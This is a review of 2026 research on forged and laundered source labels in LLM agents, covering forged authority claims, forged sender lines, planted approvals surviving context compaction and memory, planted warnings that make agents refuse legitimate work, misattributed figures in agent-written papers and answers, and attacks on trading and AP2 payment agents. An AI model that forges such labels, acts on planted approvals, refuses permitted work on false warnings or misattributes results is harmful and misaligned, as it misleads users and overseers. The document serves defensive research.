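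A rule fixed in advance required Leong to halt the analysis if the first layer was already too informative, and it was. The stricter test therefore can't show whether the models have some deeper representation of a source. The probes also don't show that models use the markers they encode. Leong pushed the activations of seven models along the direction that separated the sources, and in 1,895 trials this never changed whether the model mentioned the tool in question. Mentions are a crude measure, since a model can mention a tool while refusing to use it.

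### Forged authority and false suspicion

Asking a model to look for forgeries takes less work than probing it. Leong gave ten models a record containing a false claim of high authority and a request to delete files, and told them to analyse such claims before acting. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4.1 mini detected the forgery in 98.7 percent of trials and deleted the files anyway in 99.3 percent. The revised version withdraws the conclusion that the model recognised the forgery. GPT-4.1 mini had examined the false claim and accepted it as true. The detection score came from a search for keywords such as "fabricated", and in a repeat of the experiment the search mostly matched sentences saying that nothing looked fabricated. Two other models judged the 150 repeated trials and did not agree on a detection in any of them.

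Most of the ten models became suspicious when told to look, and seven deleted nothing in the repeat. In a further run, Leong checked whether the suspicion was selective by giving the models a neutral maintenance note that claimed no authority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged both the forged record and the harmless note in all 150 trials of each. GPT-5.4 flagged the note in 87 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none.

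A forged claim of authority can make a model less likely to comply. Leong also tried a casual request from a colleague, who claimed no special role and said that the directory held old scratch files. When not told to look for forgeries, all ten models carried out the request in at least 71 of 150 trials, and six did so more often than when the record claimed authority. The casual request gave a reason and the system prompt did not forbid deletion, so compliance was not clearly a mistake. Still, a model trained to distrust explicit claims of authority may comply with casual requests that make no such claim.

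### A forged sender in messages between agents

In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) studied forged labels in messages sent through Agent2Agent, a standard protocol for communication between agents. An attacking agent asked the target to install a harmful tool. Han compared two true labels that the target's own software put on the incoming message. The weak label indicated only that the message had come through the protocol. The strong label identified the sender as another agent and marked the message as untrusted, and an explanation in the system prompt supported the label.

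In half of the runs, the attacker added one line at the top of the message claiming that the local user had sent it directly. The genuine label stayed in place, so the model received two contradictory statements about the sender. Han ran each combination 100 times on each of three agent programs, dividing the runs equally among five models. The table shows the rate of semantic breach, the share of runs in which the model did not simply refuse, including runs in which other software later blocked the attack.

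| Agent program | Weak label | Weak label and forged sender | Strong label | Strong label and forged sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42% | 49% | 13% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | 69% | 86% | 28% | 23% |
| Hermes | 72% | 71% | 34% | 52% |

With no label, the rate was 74 percent for Claude Code and 84 percent for OpenClaw. A true label therefore lowered the rate substantially, and by much more than in the search experiment. But one forged line raised Claude Code's rate from 13 to 52 percent, which eliminated the strong label's advantage over the weak one. (Claude Code is Anthropic's program, but the models behind it in this study came from five other companies.) Hermes lost about half of that advantage. OpenClaw lost none, and its small drop from 28 to 23 percent could be due to chance.

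It is unclear why the programs differ, because when Han switched programs, both the label's position and the instructions around it changed. The effect also depended on the model. In Claude Code with the strong label, the forged line raised the breach rate by 75 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and by 70 for Kimi K2.7 Code, but Qwen3.8-Max's rate stayed at zero. These figures rest on 20 runs each. Han's attacker also used the same line against every program, so a more persistent attacker might do better against OpenClaw.

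### Forged tags when the agent can check

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) examines the opposite harm, in which an agent refuses legitimate work. An attacker plants a false warning in a document, such as an urgent compliance hold, and the agent stops. Telling agents to be cautious made this much worse. With Gemini 3 Flash, the share of tasks blocked by the warning rose from 9.8 to 86.3 percent, although the model still completed 96 percent of the same tasks without the warning. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected that the file's official record listed it as approved with no restrictions, but stopped anyway because of the warning banner.

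As a remedy, Xiao tagged each record with the trustworthiness of its source. The remedy also included a prompt instruction for the agent not to stop solely because of an unverified source's claim, but to check the claim against official records or the document itself. Xiao then forged the tag so that the false warning appeared to come from a verified system source. In a separate condition, Xiao altered the official approval record as well.

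| Tasks and model | Stopped, true tag | Stopped, forged tag | Stopped, official record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document analysis, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Document analysis, GPT-5.4 | 27% | 20% | 93% |
| Document analysis, Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 7% | 93% |
| Publishing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25% | 19% | 62% |
| Publishing, GPT-5.4 | 62% | 50% | 69% |
| Publishing, Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 69% |

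Each model attempted 15 document tasks and 16 publishing tasks, once each. In the document tasks, the forged tag changed the outcome of one task for GPT-5.4, which stopped less often, and one for Gemini. In the publishing tasks, Gemini stopped on two more tasks, while the other two models stopped less often. Altering the official record had a far larger effect, and stopping was then the right response because the record did list approval as withdrawn.

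The contrast with Han's result for Claude Code probably has little to do with which models the two researchers chose, because both studies included DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In Claude Code, the forged sender line misled it in most runs, but in Xiao's document tasks the forged tag never stopped it. The agents had different evidence available. Xiao's agents could read an approval record that the attacker had not touched, and they had instructions to do so. The transcripts that Xiao inspected show agents comparing the tag with this record. Han's agents had no record of what the user had sent. The Agent2Agent protocol carries the sender's identity in the connection's authentication data, outside the message, so the model had only two conflicting sentences to judge from.

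Xiao's forgery was also weaker than Han's. It changed the tag but not the warning's text, which still identified the warning as an unverified notice from an outside mailbox. Han's forged line contained no such wording. An attacker who removed those words from Xiao's warning might have fooled more agents, so the near-zero effect in the document tasks isn't a reliable measure of what checking alone can do.

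A later experiment in *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) supports the view that checking matters more than the label's wording. The attacker had already installed a harmful tool that an ordinary user request could trigger. A label that told the model to inspect the tool's code before using it, and to refuse if it could not, cut the breach rate from 90.6 to 9.4 percent. A meaningless label of the same length had almost no effect, and a short label that dealt only with the tool's origin was much weaker. Inspecting the code shows what the tool does, regardless of who claims to have supplied it. This protection was fragile, however, because a planted memory that the user had approved the tool raised the breach rate back to 61.7 percent.

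### Why copyable text cannot prove its origin

No improvement in reading can detect a forgery that exactly matches the text a genuine source would write, though better models would no doubt catch clumsier ones. A reader that sees only the text, whether a language model, a filter or a person, has the same input whether the text is genuine or forged, so it must respond the same way and will be wrong in one of the two cases. Deciding at random does not help, because the odds of each choice are the same in both cases.

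Usually the attacker's imitation is imperfect, and then the question is how much the difference helps. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the genuine source produces the text *x*, and let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that the attacker does. The reader has to sort every text into "genuine" or "forged". Call *A* the set of texts that it classes as forged. It wrongly rejects a genuine text with probability *P*(*A*) and wrongly accepts a forged one with probability 1 − *Q*(*A*). If genuine and forged texts are equally common, its overall error is

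½*P*(*A*) + ½(1 − *Q*(*A*)) = ½ − ½(*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)).

To make this as small as possible, the reader should make *Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*) as large as possible. It does so by putting into *A* every text that the attacker is more likely to write than the genuine source. The largest difference it can reach is the total variation distance between the two distributions,

TV = ½ × (the sum over all texts of |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|),

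which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common. The least possible error is therefore (1 − TV)/2.

As an example, suppose that records claiming to come from the bank ledger have one of three layouts.

| Layout of the source label | Genuine records | Forged records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full heading | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Short heading | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
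| Heading with a misspelt field name | 0% | 30% | 30 points |

Here TV = ½ × (0.30 + 0 + 0.30) = 0.30, and the least possible error is (1 − 0.30)/2 = 0.35. Among 100 genuine and 100 forged records, the reader does best by rejecting the 30 with the misspelling and accepting the other 170. Of the accepted records, 70 are forged, so the reader makes 70 mistakes in 200 decisions. Once the attacker corrects the spelling and copies the genuine mix of layouts, TV falls to zero and the least possible error rises to 0.50, the same as random guessing.

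Forgeries are normally much rarer than genuine records, so a reader can have a low error rate without being good at telling the two apart. If 1 percent of records are forged and they read exactly like genuine ones, the rule with the fewest errors is to accept every record, which is right 99 percent of the time but catches no forgeries.

The two distributions have to cover everything the reader sees, including the records around the suspect one. An attacker who controls only a comment field may be unable to imitate all of that, but the label swap in the treasury example produces a complete imitation. On another day, the ledger could hold 4.2 million and the forecast could be 3.1 million, and the treasury server would then send exactly the text the attacker produced.

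Probes on activations are also subject to the limit, because a model computes its activations from its input. Identical inputs produce identical activations, apart from any randomness in the computation, which carries no information about who wrote the text. Leong's probes could exceed 97 percent because the inputs contained different formatting marks. Some of those marks can still be useful because, as Leong points out, an attacker who writes a memory record does not control the role that the host's software assigns to a message. However, the role is evidence about the channel, not about whether the message names its source correctly.

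Getting below the limit requires a second input, *z*, that the attacker can't write. The reader then judges the pair (*x*, *z*), and the relevant distance is between genuine and forged pairs, which can be as high as 1 even when the texts are identical. The approval record served as *z* for Xiao's agents. Before the first of the three color-code studies, Bronder ran a version of the task in which Claude Opus 5 could call a tool that always returned the correct code. The model called the tool in all 144 trials and repeated none of the 96 wrong codes. This is close to the best case, because using the tool carried no penalty and the prompt included an invitation to use it. A cryptographic tag can also serve as *z* if software checks it outside the text and the attacker does not have the key.

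## How labels are lost or upgraded inside the agent's own processing

A record can reach an agent with a true label and lose it before the agent decides. An agent that works for hours or days cannot keep every tool result in full, so it summarises older material, saves some to a memory store and reads it back later. A language model usually rewrites the text during these steps. Label laundering is the loss or upgrading of a source label during this processing. Attackers can exploit it, but it also happens when everyone involved is honest.

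Suppose the treasury agent reads the cash forecast on Tuesday while preparing a report, and on Wednesday has to decide about the 4.0 million payment.

| Step | Text that the agent holds | State of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | 4.2 million, source: cash forecast | Correct |
| Summary of the session | Cash position is 4.2 million | Gone |
| Note in long-term memory | The company has 4.2 million available | The forecast looks like an established fact |
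| Retrieval on Wednesday | The same note, under the heading "account details from the user" | The note seems to have the user's backing |
| Decision | 4.2 million covers 4.0 million, so pay | The forecast has replaced the ledger balance |

The number is correct in every row, and a person taking notes might well shorten the first line the same way. A cautious agent would query the ledger again on Wednesday, but an agent has less reason to do so if it finds a balance in its own memory.

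### Summarising a long session

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens. When a session approaches that limit, the runtime has a model summarise the conversation, discards the original and continues from the summary. This is called context compaction. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) examined how it treats labels in nine coding agents.

During a session, the runtime stores each message with a role, such as user or tool. Before summarising, five of the nine agents (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) turn the whole conversation into one string, in which only a short text marker before each message shows who wrote it. These agents do not escape imitation markers inside tool results. If a web page contains the marker for a user's message, the text after it looks exactly like something the user typed, and a summariser that works correctly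 will record it as the user's instruction. The other four agents (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue) keep the role in a separate field, which text on a web page cannot change.

Dabirsiaghi gave all nine agents tool output containing the same forged approval, which said the user had already agreed to run a setup script. Over 15 runs per agent, the five that use a single string recorded the approval as the user's in 87 to 100 percent of summaries, and the four that keep roles separate never did. Those four agents' summaries often kept the planted words, but as a document's claim. In a separate comparison using pi's method, the summary attributed the words to the user in 87 percent of cases with the false marker and 6 percent without it. Escaping the markers should therefore remove most of the problem, although this is an inference from the comparison.

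A further test measured whether an agent would act on such a summary. In a session of about 26,000 tokens, the agent ran the script in 5 of 5 runs after a forged approval, 5 of 5 after a genuine one and 0 of 5 with no approval. At about 263,000 tokens, it ran the script in 2 of 5 runs after each kind of approval. The agent was no better at spotting the forgery in the longer session, since it ran the script just as rarely after a genuine approval. With five runs per group, the two rates could still differ somewhat, but there is little reason to expect this because the summary presents both approvals as the user's.

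The forged approval probably had less effect in the longer session because it was one line among many. A model rated its prominence in the summary from 1 to 5, averaging 5.0 for the short session and 3.0 for the long one. Moving the approval to the end of a long session raised execution to 4 of 5. Planting it four times lowered execution to zero, apparently because the summariser treated the copies as boilerplate.

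Dabirsiaghi qualifies the comparison of forged and genuine approvals with results from live runs of the pi program. The comparison gave the finished summary to a fresh agent, but in a real session the same agent reads the planted text first. In the live runs, that agent usually inspected the script and refused to run it. The refusal then went into the summary along with the forged approval and stopped the attack about half the time. After compaction, the agent ran the script in 3 of 6 sessions with the forged line and 0 of 5 without it. In one successful attack, the summary kept the agent's findings, including that the script came over an unencrypted connection, but added that the user had now approved it.

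The live result also depended on what the user typed next. The 3 of 6 result came from sessions where the user typed "ok, what's next?". When the user typed only "ok", the agent did not run the script in any of three sessions. After a mildly urgent message, it ran the script both with and without the forgery.

The second qualification is that the script was harmless. Agents never ran a version that would have stolen credentials, even when they stated the forged approval as fact. Every agent that ran the harmless script used an OpenAI model, so the rates may not apply to other models.

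An agent's own written checks offer some protection. When Dabirsiaghi put a thorough, sceptical inspection of the script into the session, the agent ran the script in only 1 of 40 attacks. The 40 included attacks that forged the agent's reasoning or a matching checksum. A summariser can check a claimed inspection against the rest of the transcript, but it has nothing to check a user's approval against.

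Later summaries do not restore a lost label. Across 54 chains of five successive summaries, the planted claim never appeared or disappeared after the first round, and its attribution changed in only two chains. The runtime can still correct some wrong attributions, because it keeps the user's real messages outside the summary. Dabirsiaghi checked each claim that a summary attributed to the user against those messages and the untrusted text. This caught 77 percent of laundered claims and wrongly downgraded 2 percent of legitimate content. An attacker who imitates the user's wording would probably evade the check more often, but nobody has tested that.

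### From the summary to long-term memory

Labels can also be lost in long-term memory, which, unlike compaction, carries information into later sessions. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, showed that this can happen without any forged marker. In their tests, an agent reads outside material during one task, a model condenses it into a memory, and the agent retrieves that memory during a later task. In one example, a web page recommends resuming workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup, and the model stores the recommendation as "user workflow memory". The note contains nothing that sounds malicious, and nothing in the later task shows that the user never chose the workflow.

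The agent took the unauthorised action in 93.3 percent of synthetic cases when Qwen2.5-14B had written its memories. A filter for injected prompts did not change that rate. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, agents acted on the memories less often, but 95.8 to 100 percent of the memories still presented outside material as user history or something similar. Six small, older open-weight models wrote the memories, without instructions to track sources. The rates are therefore better evidence about careless memory design than about current commercial products.

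Xu and colleagues propose a rule that they call source-authority non-amplification. Condensing information may preserve it, but may never raise its authority. The runtime stores each memory's source in fields that the memory-writing model cannot change, and ranks sources from lowest to highest as unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. If a claim *q* in a memory rests on observations *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, then

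authority(*q*) ≤ the lowest of authority(*o*₁), …, authority(*o*ₙ).

The rule applies to each claim separately. Suppose a note contains a supplier's bank account number from a web page and a payment limit the user has confirmed. The limit keeps the user's authority, and the account number remains external. A claim based on both is also external. Including the words "user-confirmed" in the note does not raise a claim's authority, because the runtime takes authority only from its own fields. A recorded event, such as the user pressing a confirmation button, can raise it, but only for the same user, target, type of risk and scope.

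### Fixing the origin when data is written

The non-amplification rule works only if the runtime still has a record of where a memory came from. Louck (2026) argues in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that software must therefore create that record when it writes the memory. A later check has to rely on the memory's content or on a stored link to its source material, and rewriting can change the content and drop the link.

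Louck calls a defence malleable if someone can raise an item's authority without the consent of a trusted party. If *D*(*x*) is the authority that a defence gives to item *x*, the defence is malleable when *D*(*τ*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*) for some item *x* and some series of laundering steps *τ*. The steps use three channels:

- **Self-summarisation.** The agent rewrites outside text in its own words, and the result looks like the agent's own note.
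- **Trusted-tool echo.** A trusted tool receives the attacker's text as input and returns it, so the text seems to come from the tool.
- **Manufactured corroboration.** The attacker plants the same claim in several places, and the copies seem to confirm one another.

In Louck's origin-bound memory, a monitor outside the model assigns each item an origin based on the channel it arrived through, not its wording. A note that draws on untrusted text stays untrusted however the agent phrases it. Output from a trusted tool is untrusted if any of the tool's inputs were. The monitor also ignores repetition, to guard against manufactured corroboration. It lets an untrusted item support a consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user authorises that exact action.

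Louck tested the design formally by describing it in TLA+, a mathematical language for modelling systems, and having a program examine every state the model could reach. The model was small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two independent sources. The security property was that no untrusted item ever triggers a consequential action without the required confirmation or authorisation.

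Gates that relied on content or on links to earlier material violated this property. The program produced a short counterexample in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it. The property also failed when Louck switched off the recording of origins at write time. With the full design, the property held in all 3,270 reachable states. The program also confirmed that no single step can break the property from any state, reachable or not, that meets a set of basic conditions. Louck argues from this that the result holds for any number of memories and sessions, but that last part of the argument was not machine-checked.

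The proof assumes that the monitor gives every arriving item the right origin, that the channels are authenticated, and that the attacker controls neither the cryptography nor the user's authorisations. It therefore covers what happens to a label after the monitor has assigned it. The ledger balance and the forecast in the treasury example come from one server, so Louck's monitor and the ranking that Xu and colleagues use would both classify them as output from a trusted tool. Confusing one with the other would not raise the authority of either, so neither scheme would detect the error. To detect it, both would need finer categories and a reliable way to tell the two records apart on arrival.

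Louck also compared defences in simulated tasks with eight models. With no defence, 68 percent of laundered attacks succeeded. Scoring memories by how trustworthy their content looked stopped every direct attack but did not change the success rate of laundered ones. Tracking links to earlier material lowered that rate to 47 percent, and origin-bound memory lowered it to zero. A stricter version of link tracking, which refused to act on unclear links, stopped laundering by self-summarisation, but 74 percent of tool-echo attacks still succeeded. The stricter version also blocked all legitimate actions whose history was unclear. Louck designed the benchmark and implemented the competing defences, so an independent comparison would be more persuasive.

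Recorded origins also survived in Mem0, a commercial memory system that rewrites what it stores, because the monitor kept them outside the rewritten text. The poisoned memories caused harmful actions in 50 percent of episodes without the defence and in none of 96 with it. The defence creates extra work for the user, who must approve any action that depends on untrusted information unless that information has two independent confirmations. It also does not stop untrusted memories from biasing an ordinary written answer.

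### Correct facts credited to the wrong source

An agent decides which source to credit when it writes an answer, so it can credit the wrong one even when every memory and tool result is genuine. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) calls one form of this error cross-source conflation. (A different tool released in July 2026 has the same name.) In the paper's example, an answer states that, according to the patient's chart, the drug empagliflozin reduced deaths. A clinical-trial abstract supports the claim about the drug, but the chart contains only the patient's diagnosis and medications. A checker that pools all the evidence accepts the sentence because the abstract supports the claim.

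ProvenanceGuard keeps sources separate when it checks an answer. It splits the answer into individual claims, finds the source whose text is closest in meaning to each claim, and tests whether that source supports the claim. It then compares this source with the one the answer credits. On 260 claims from medical agents, it identified the right source 85.8 percent of the time, and it detected all 50 wrong attributions that the researchers had deliberately inserted. About a third of the claims it blocked in the main test had adequate support. In a harder test with many similar sources, it got both the source and its relation to the claim right only 22.9 percent of the time. Alvarez and colleagues note that their collection of agent runs does not show how common conflation is in practice.

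*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) gives a better indication of how often agents misattribute results in research papers. The researchers studied papers by nine AI agents from a public benchmark in which only 21 of 135 papers had passed an integrity review. They tried to trace 211 numerical results from 18 of the papers to the agents' own files. Of these, 158 came from the experiment that the paper described, 47 were in the files but belonged to something else, and only 6 had no source. Misattribution thus accounted for 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 81 percent after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample.

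Some of the errors were easy to make, such as reporting one run's result as the average of three, or crediting the new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. Others probably came from careless searching. One paper reported a cost multiplier of 1.57, and the only match in the files was a step's running time of 1.57 seconds.

### Why value matching misses these errors

The obvious automatic check is to look for each reported number in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this check correctly rejected 13 percent of unsupported numbers (its specificity) in a sample held out for a final test, and 5 percent in the earlier sample.

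The check searches the files for each number and can reject only those that appear nowhere, so it catches few errors when most are misattributions. A misattributed number is in the files under a different source, so the search accepts it. Of the 14 unsupported numbers in the final sample, annotators found 12 attributed to the wrong source and 2 that appeared nowhere, so the check could reject at most 2 of the 14, or 14 percent. The sample is small, but a larger one with the same mix of errors would give much the same result.

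Coincidental matches weaken the check further. Over both samples, it rejected only 3 of the 53 unsupported numbers, so at least 3 of the 6 numbers with no source matched something unrelated. Agents' files contain so many numbers that when the researchers altered the last digits of reported values, 88 percent of the altered values also matched an entry somewhere.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around it in the files. If *C* is the set of words near the number in the paper and *E* the set near a matching entry, the score is

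*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|),

where |*C*| is the number of words in *C*. The checker certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and beats the scores of ten slightly altered values. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749, which matched an entry named `half_chain_entropy_bits` with a score of 0.38, and the checker certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That number matched 24 entries, but the best was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not.

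Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 came from the right source. The checker is much less useful for finding errors, because it certified only about a third of the traceable numbers in the final sample, and most of the numbers it left uncertified were also traceable. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised 95 percent of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

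Financial analysis has the same problem, because a number's source often determines its meaning. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White et al., 2026) asked three agents 540 questions about US company filings. One question was how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, a number it had copied correctly from a filing. But that was the holding of a single firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

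NumTrace scores the number and its meaning separately. The value check tests whether the digits and arithmetic match the cited source. The meaning check, which Zhu and colleagues call "binding" in a non-cryptographic sense, tests whether the number refers to the right entity, accounting concept, period, unit and scope. *V* is 1 if a claim passes the value check and 0 if it fails, and *B* is defined the same way for the meaning check. The rate of "right number, wrong account" errors is the average of *V*(1 − *B*) over all scored claims. The table gives pass rates for all questions and for those about Form 13F, on which investment managers report their holdings.

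| Agent | Value, all | Meaning, all | Value, Form 13F | Meaning, Form 13F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 97.9% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 97.7% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 92.9% | 65.4% |

Between 67.5 and 81.8 percent of each agent's failing claims had the right number but the wrong account. The scoring rules also count correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs in this category. Without those cases, the share is 54 to 72 percent. On questions about groups of related managers, which were the hardest, about 91 percent of claims passed the value check but only 41.9 to 48.5 percent passed the meaning check. Half of the "right number, wrong account" errors on these questions gave one manager's own holding as the group's total.

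The exact rates are uncertain. Each agent answered each question once, and the group questions cover only nine usable groups. The agents also sometimes failed to retrieve the filings they needed, which explains some of the Form 13F errors. After reviewing a sample, a financial analyst estimated that the automatic scorer wrongly failed about 20 percent of the claims it rejected on meaning and wrongly passed about 5 percent of those it accepted. On group questions, the scorer seems to have passed too many claims, since the analyst judged 11 of 14 sampled claims wrong after the scorer had passed their meaning.

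Even comparing the agent's number with the correct answer does not catch every error of this kind. In 37 of the 374 "right number, wrong account" claims that had a numerical reference answer, the agent's number matched it. Most of these were pension-like balances for executives, which the agent had assigned to the wrong period.

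## Who could alter labels in finance and operations

The agents that reported one manager's shares as a whole group's holding made that mistake without anyone's help. Someone who wants a particular wrong decision could cause a similar error on purpose if they can reach the label. A threat model describes such a person in four parts:

- what the attacker can write
- what the attacker can see
- what the attacker wants
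- which components the defender trusts to work honestly

To swap the labels in the treasury example, the attacker must be able to write to both source fields. Let *b* be the ledger balance, *f* the forecast and *p* the payment. With true labels, the agent pays if *b* ≥ *p*, and after a swap it pays if *f* ≥ *p*. The swap changes the outcome only when the payment lies between the two figures. If *b* < *p* ≤ *f*, the company pays without enough money in the account. If *f* < *p* ≤ *b*, it holds back a payment it could afford. An attacker who can see both figures can wait for a suitable day, but one who can't has to guess, and a wrong guess may block a routine payment and prompt someone to investigate.

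The attacker's aim determines which of these errors is worth causing. A supplier may want its money early, while a competitor may only want to delay someone else's payment. A label from the treasury server settles where a figure came from if the company trusts that server, but it proves nothing if the server's operator is the attacker.

### Five kinds of access

An outside party who fills in one field, such as a supplier writing a payment reference, has the least access. The supplier can't edit the source field and can only imitate a source label in the text it writes. It also sees little of the company's data, although it may know how the records are usually laid out.

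A data vendor writes every field of its own feed, including the source, time and status. The vendor, or anyone who broke into its systems, could label an estimate as a closing price. The vendor has no access to the bank's records, so the company can still compare the feed with another source.

The operator of a tool server can do more because the server collects figures from several systems and labels them. This operator can perform all five label operations, and can also see the agent's requests and infer what the agent is about to decide. An insider with database access can change stored labels before the server reads them. Insiders often know the payment schedule too, but they risk leaving a trace if the database records who made each change.

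A gateway is a program that passes calls between a company's agents and its tool servers, often to control access and keep logs. An attacker who takes over the gateway can read and rewrite results from every server behind it. Comparing answers from two servers will not help if both pass through the same gateway.

The decisions in this table are invented examples.

| Attacker | Label within reach | Possible wrong decision |
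|---|---|---|
| Outside party who fills one field | An imitation label inside its own text | The agent takes a supplier's note for a bank confirmation and releases a payment |
| Data vendor | Source, time and status on its own feed | The agent trades on an estimate labelled as a closing price |
| Tool-server operator | Every label the server returns | The agent pays 4.0 million on the strength of a forecast |
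| Insider with database access | Labels in the tables they can edit | The agent approves a loan because a draft valuation is marked as audited |
| Compromised gateway | Labels on results from every server behind it | The agent pays from one account because it has read another account's balance |

### Market data and news

Trading agents read a lot of material from outside the company that runs them. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) rated 15 published designs for such agents using a framework called FARSIGHT. FARSIGHT's threat model for information sources assumes that the agent does not authenticate its feeds. The attacker can forge, delay or selectively alter news and market data, but can't touch the agent's prompts or model. The attacker aims to steer the agent's trades, often after taking a position that will profit from them.

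To earn full credit for protecting its information sources, a design had to record where information came from and confirm it with a second source before acting. None of the 15 papers describes either measure. Eight designs earned partial credit, six for combining signals through methods such as voting or debate and two for using curated or simulated inputs. The other seven earned none. These ratings are based only on what the papers describe, so a running system might have protections that its paper omits. The seven designs with released code contain no way to place an order, so a company would have to connect them to a broker itself.

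The code review found a place where someone could forge a label. TradingAgents, a design with over 100,000 stars on GitHub, keeps a log of past decisions for use in later runs. The model writes text into this log and can reproduce the marker that separates one entry from the next. Injected text could therefore add a decision the agent never made, along with a lesson supposedly learned from it. Wang and Saxena identified this weakness by reading the code and do not report an attack that used it.

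One experiment tested how three models traded on false news. Each model held 300 shares and saw recent prices. In some cases, it also saw a report, with no source named, that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating the company. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them. Luna never sold without the report. The missing source label therefore did little to stop the models from selling.

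The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets, each under the source it originally appeared under.

| Hoax | Original route | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | Wire service | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Hacked news account | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Fake verified accounts | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
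| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | Fake verified account | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna usually held its shares after the Associated Press and Pentagon stories, with the explanation that the stories needed confirmation, but it sold every time after the press release. Gemini's result for the Associated Press tweet depended on whether the tweet named Barack Obama. The table gives the result for a version that mentioned "the President". When the tweet named Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28 percent of cases and often identified the story as the 2013 hoax. Its apparent memory of that event would not help against a new hoax.

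These cases also show a limit of authentication. The tweet came from the Associated Press account, so checking the account would have confirmed the label, even though the label was wrong about who had written the message. Wang and Saxena conclude that all four hoaxes would probably have passed a check of the source label alone. A second source could have exposed them because the stories were false, unlike the values in a label swap.

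The harm can spread beyond the company that runs the agent. In a simulated market for a thinly traded stock, the SEC headline caused the price to fall at least 5 percent in 92 percent of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents, and in every run with 300 or more. When every agent had to confirm the headline elsewhere, the agents had no effect on the price. But when that check failed for a random half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88 percent of runs.

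### Payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, lets a shopping agent pay on a user's behalf. Its main protection is a pair of signed statements called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. The merchant signs a record of the checkout, and both mandates contain the hash of that record. If someone attaches the payment mandate to a different purchase, the hashes do not match and verification fails. However, the mandates' signatures do not protect the catalogue entries, price quotes and messages from other agents that the agent reads before this check.

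*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to version 0.2 of the protocol. Thirteen concern supply chains and trust roots, meaning the software, directories and identities that a payment relies on before anyone checks a mandate. Six of the 13 involve running software, models or prompts that the operator did not intend to use, four involve how an agent finds its trading partners, and three involve the identity of servers and other parties during a session. The paper rates eight of the 48 threats, including three of these 13, as high risk in at least one type of deployment, assuming no added defences. The counts do not indicate how often attackers use these weaknesses.

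The catalogue describes attackers by their access, knowledge and goal, which correspond to the first three parts of the threat model above. The fourth part comes from its assumptions that the standard cryptography can be trusted, that programs follow AP2's rules for using it, and that no language model runs the screen where the user approves a mandate.

One of their demonstrations comes close to a false source label on a correct value. Several businesses on a payments platform share a set of tool servers, and a camera shop's competitor runs one of the servers. The competitor offers a tool called `checkout.quote_v2`, which resembles the real `checkout.quote`. The shopping agent searches all connected servers for a matching name, so some of its requests go to the competitor. The competitor returns correct quotes, so checking the price reveals nothing wrong.

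The damage comes from the live transaction identifiers that the competitor learns from each request. It uses them to call tools at the credential provider, the party that releases payment credentials. Those tools are not meant for merchants, but the provider accepts the calls because they arrive over a legitimate connection, and the audit trail records only the platform. The false source therefore matters even though the quotes are right and the agent does not make a wrong decision about the price because of it.

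Another demonstration uses `risk_data`, a field that accompanies the payment mandate. In AP2's reference implementation, the shopping agent fills in this field and no verifier checks where the content came from. A fraudster with a stolen card runs their own agent and enters a low risk score and a claim that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. The credential provider releases the credential, and the payment processor skips that check. The values are false here too, but the attack works because the recipients treat the fraudster's own statement as a risk assessment.

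A label such as the name of the treasury server can also be accurate but too coarse to be useful. When an agent buys through a marketplace, the signed records may name only the marketplace, not the seller that set the terms.

Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they ran the attacks on a testbed they had built. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise wrote in *SoK* that AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work under the stated conditions, but not that any live payment service meets those conditions.

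### Financial advice

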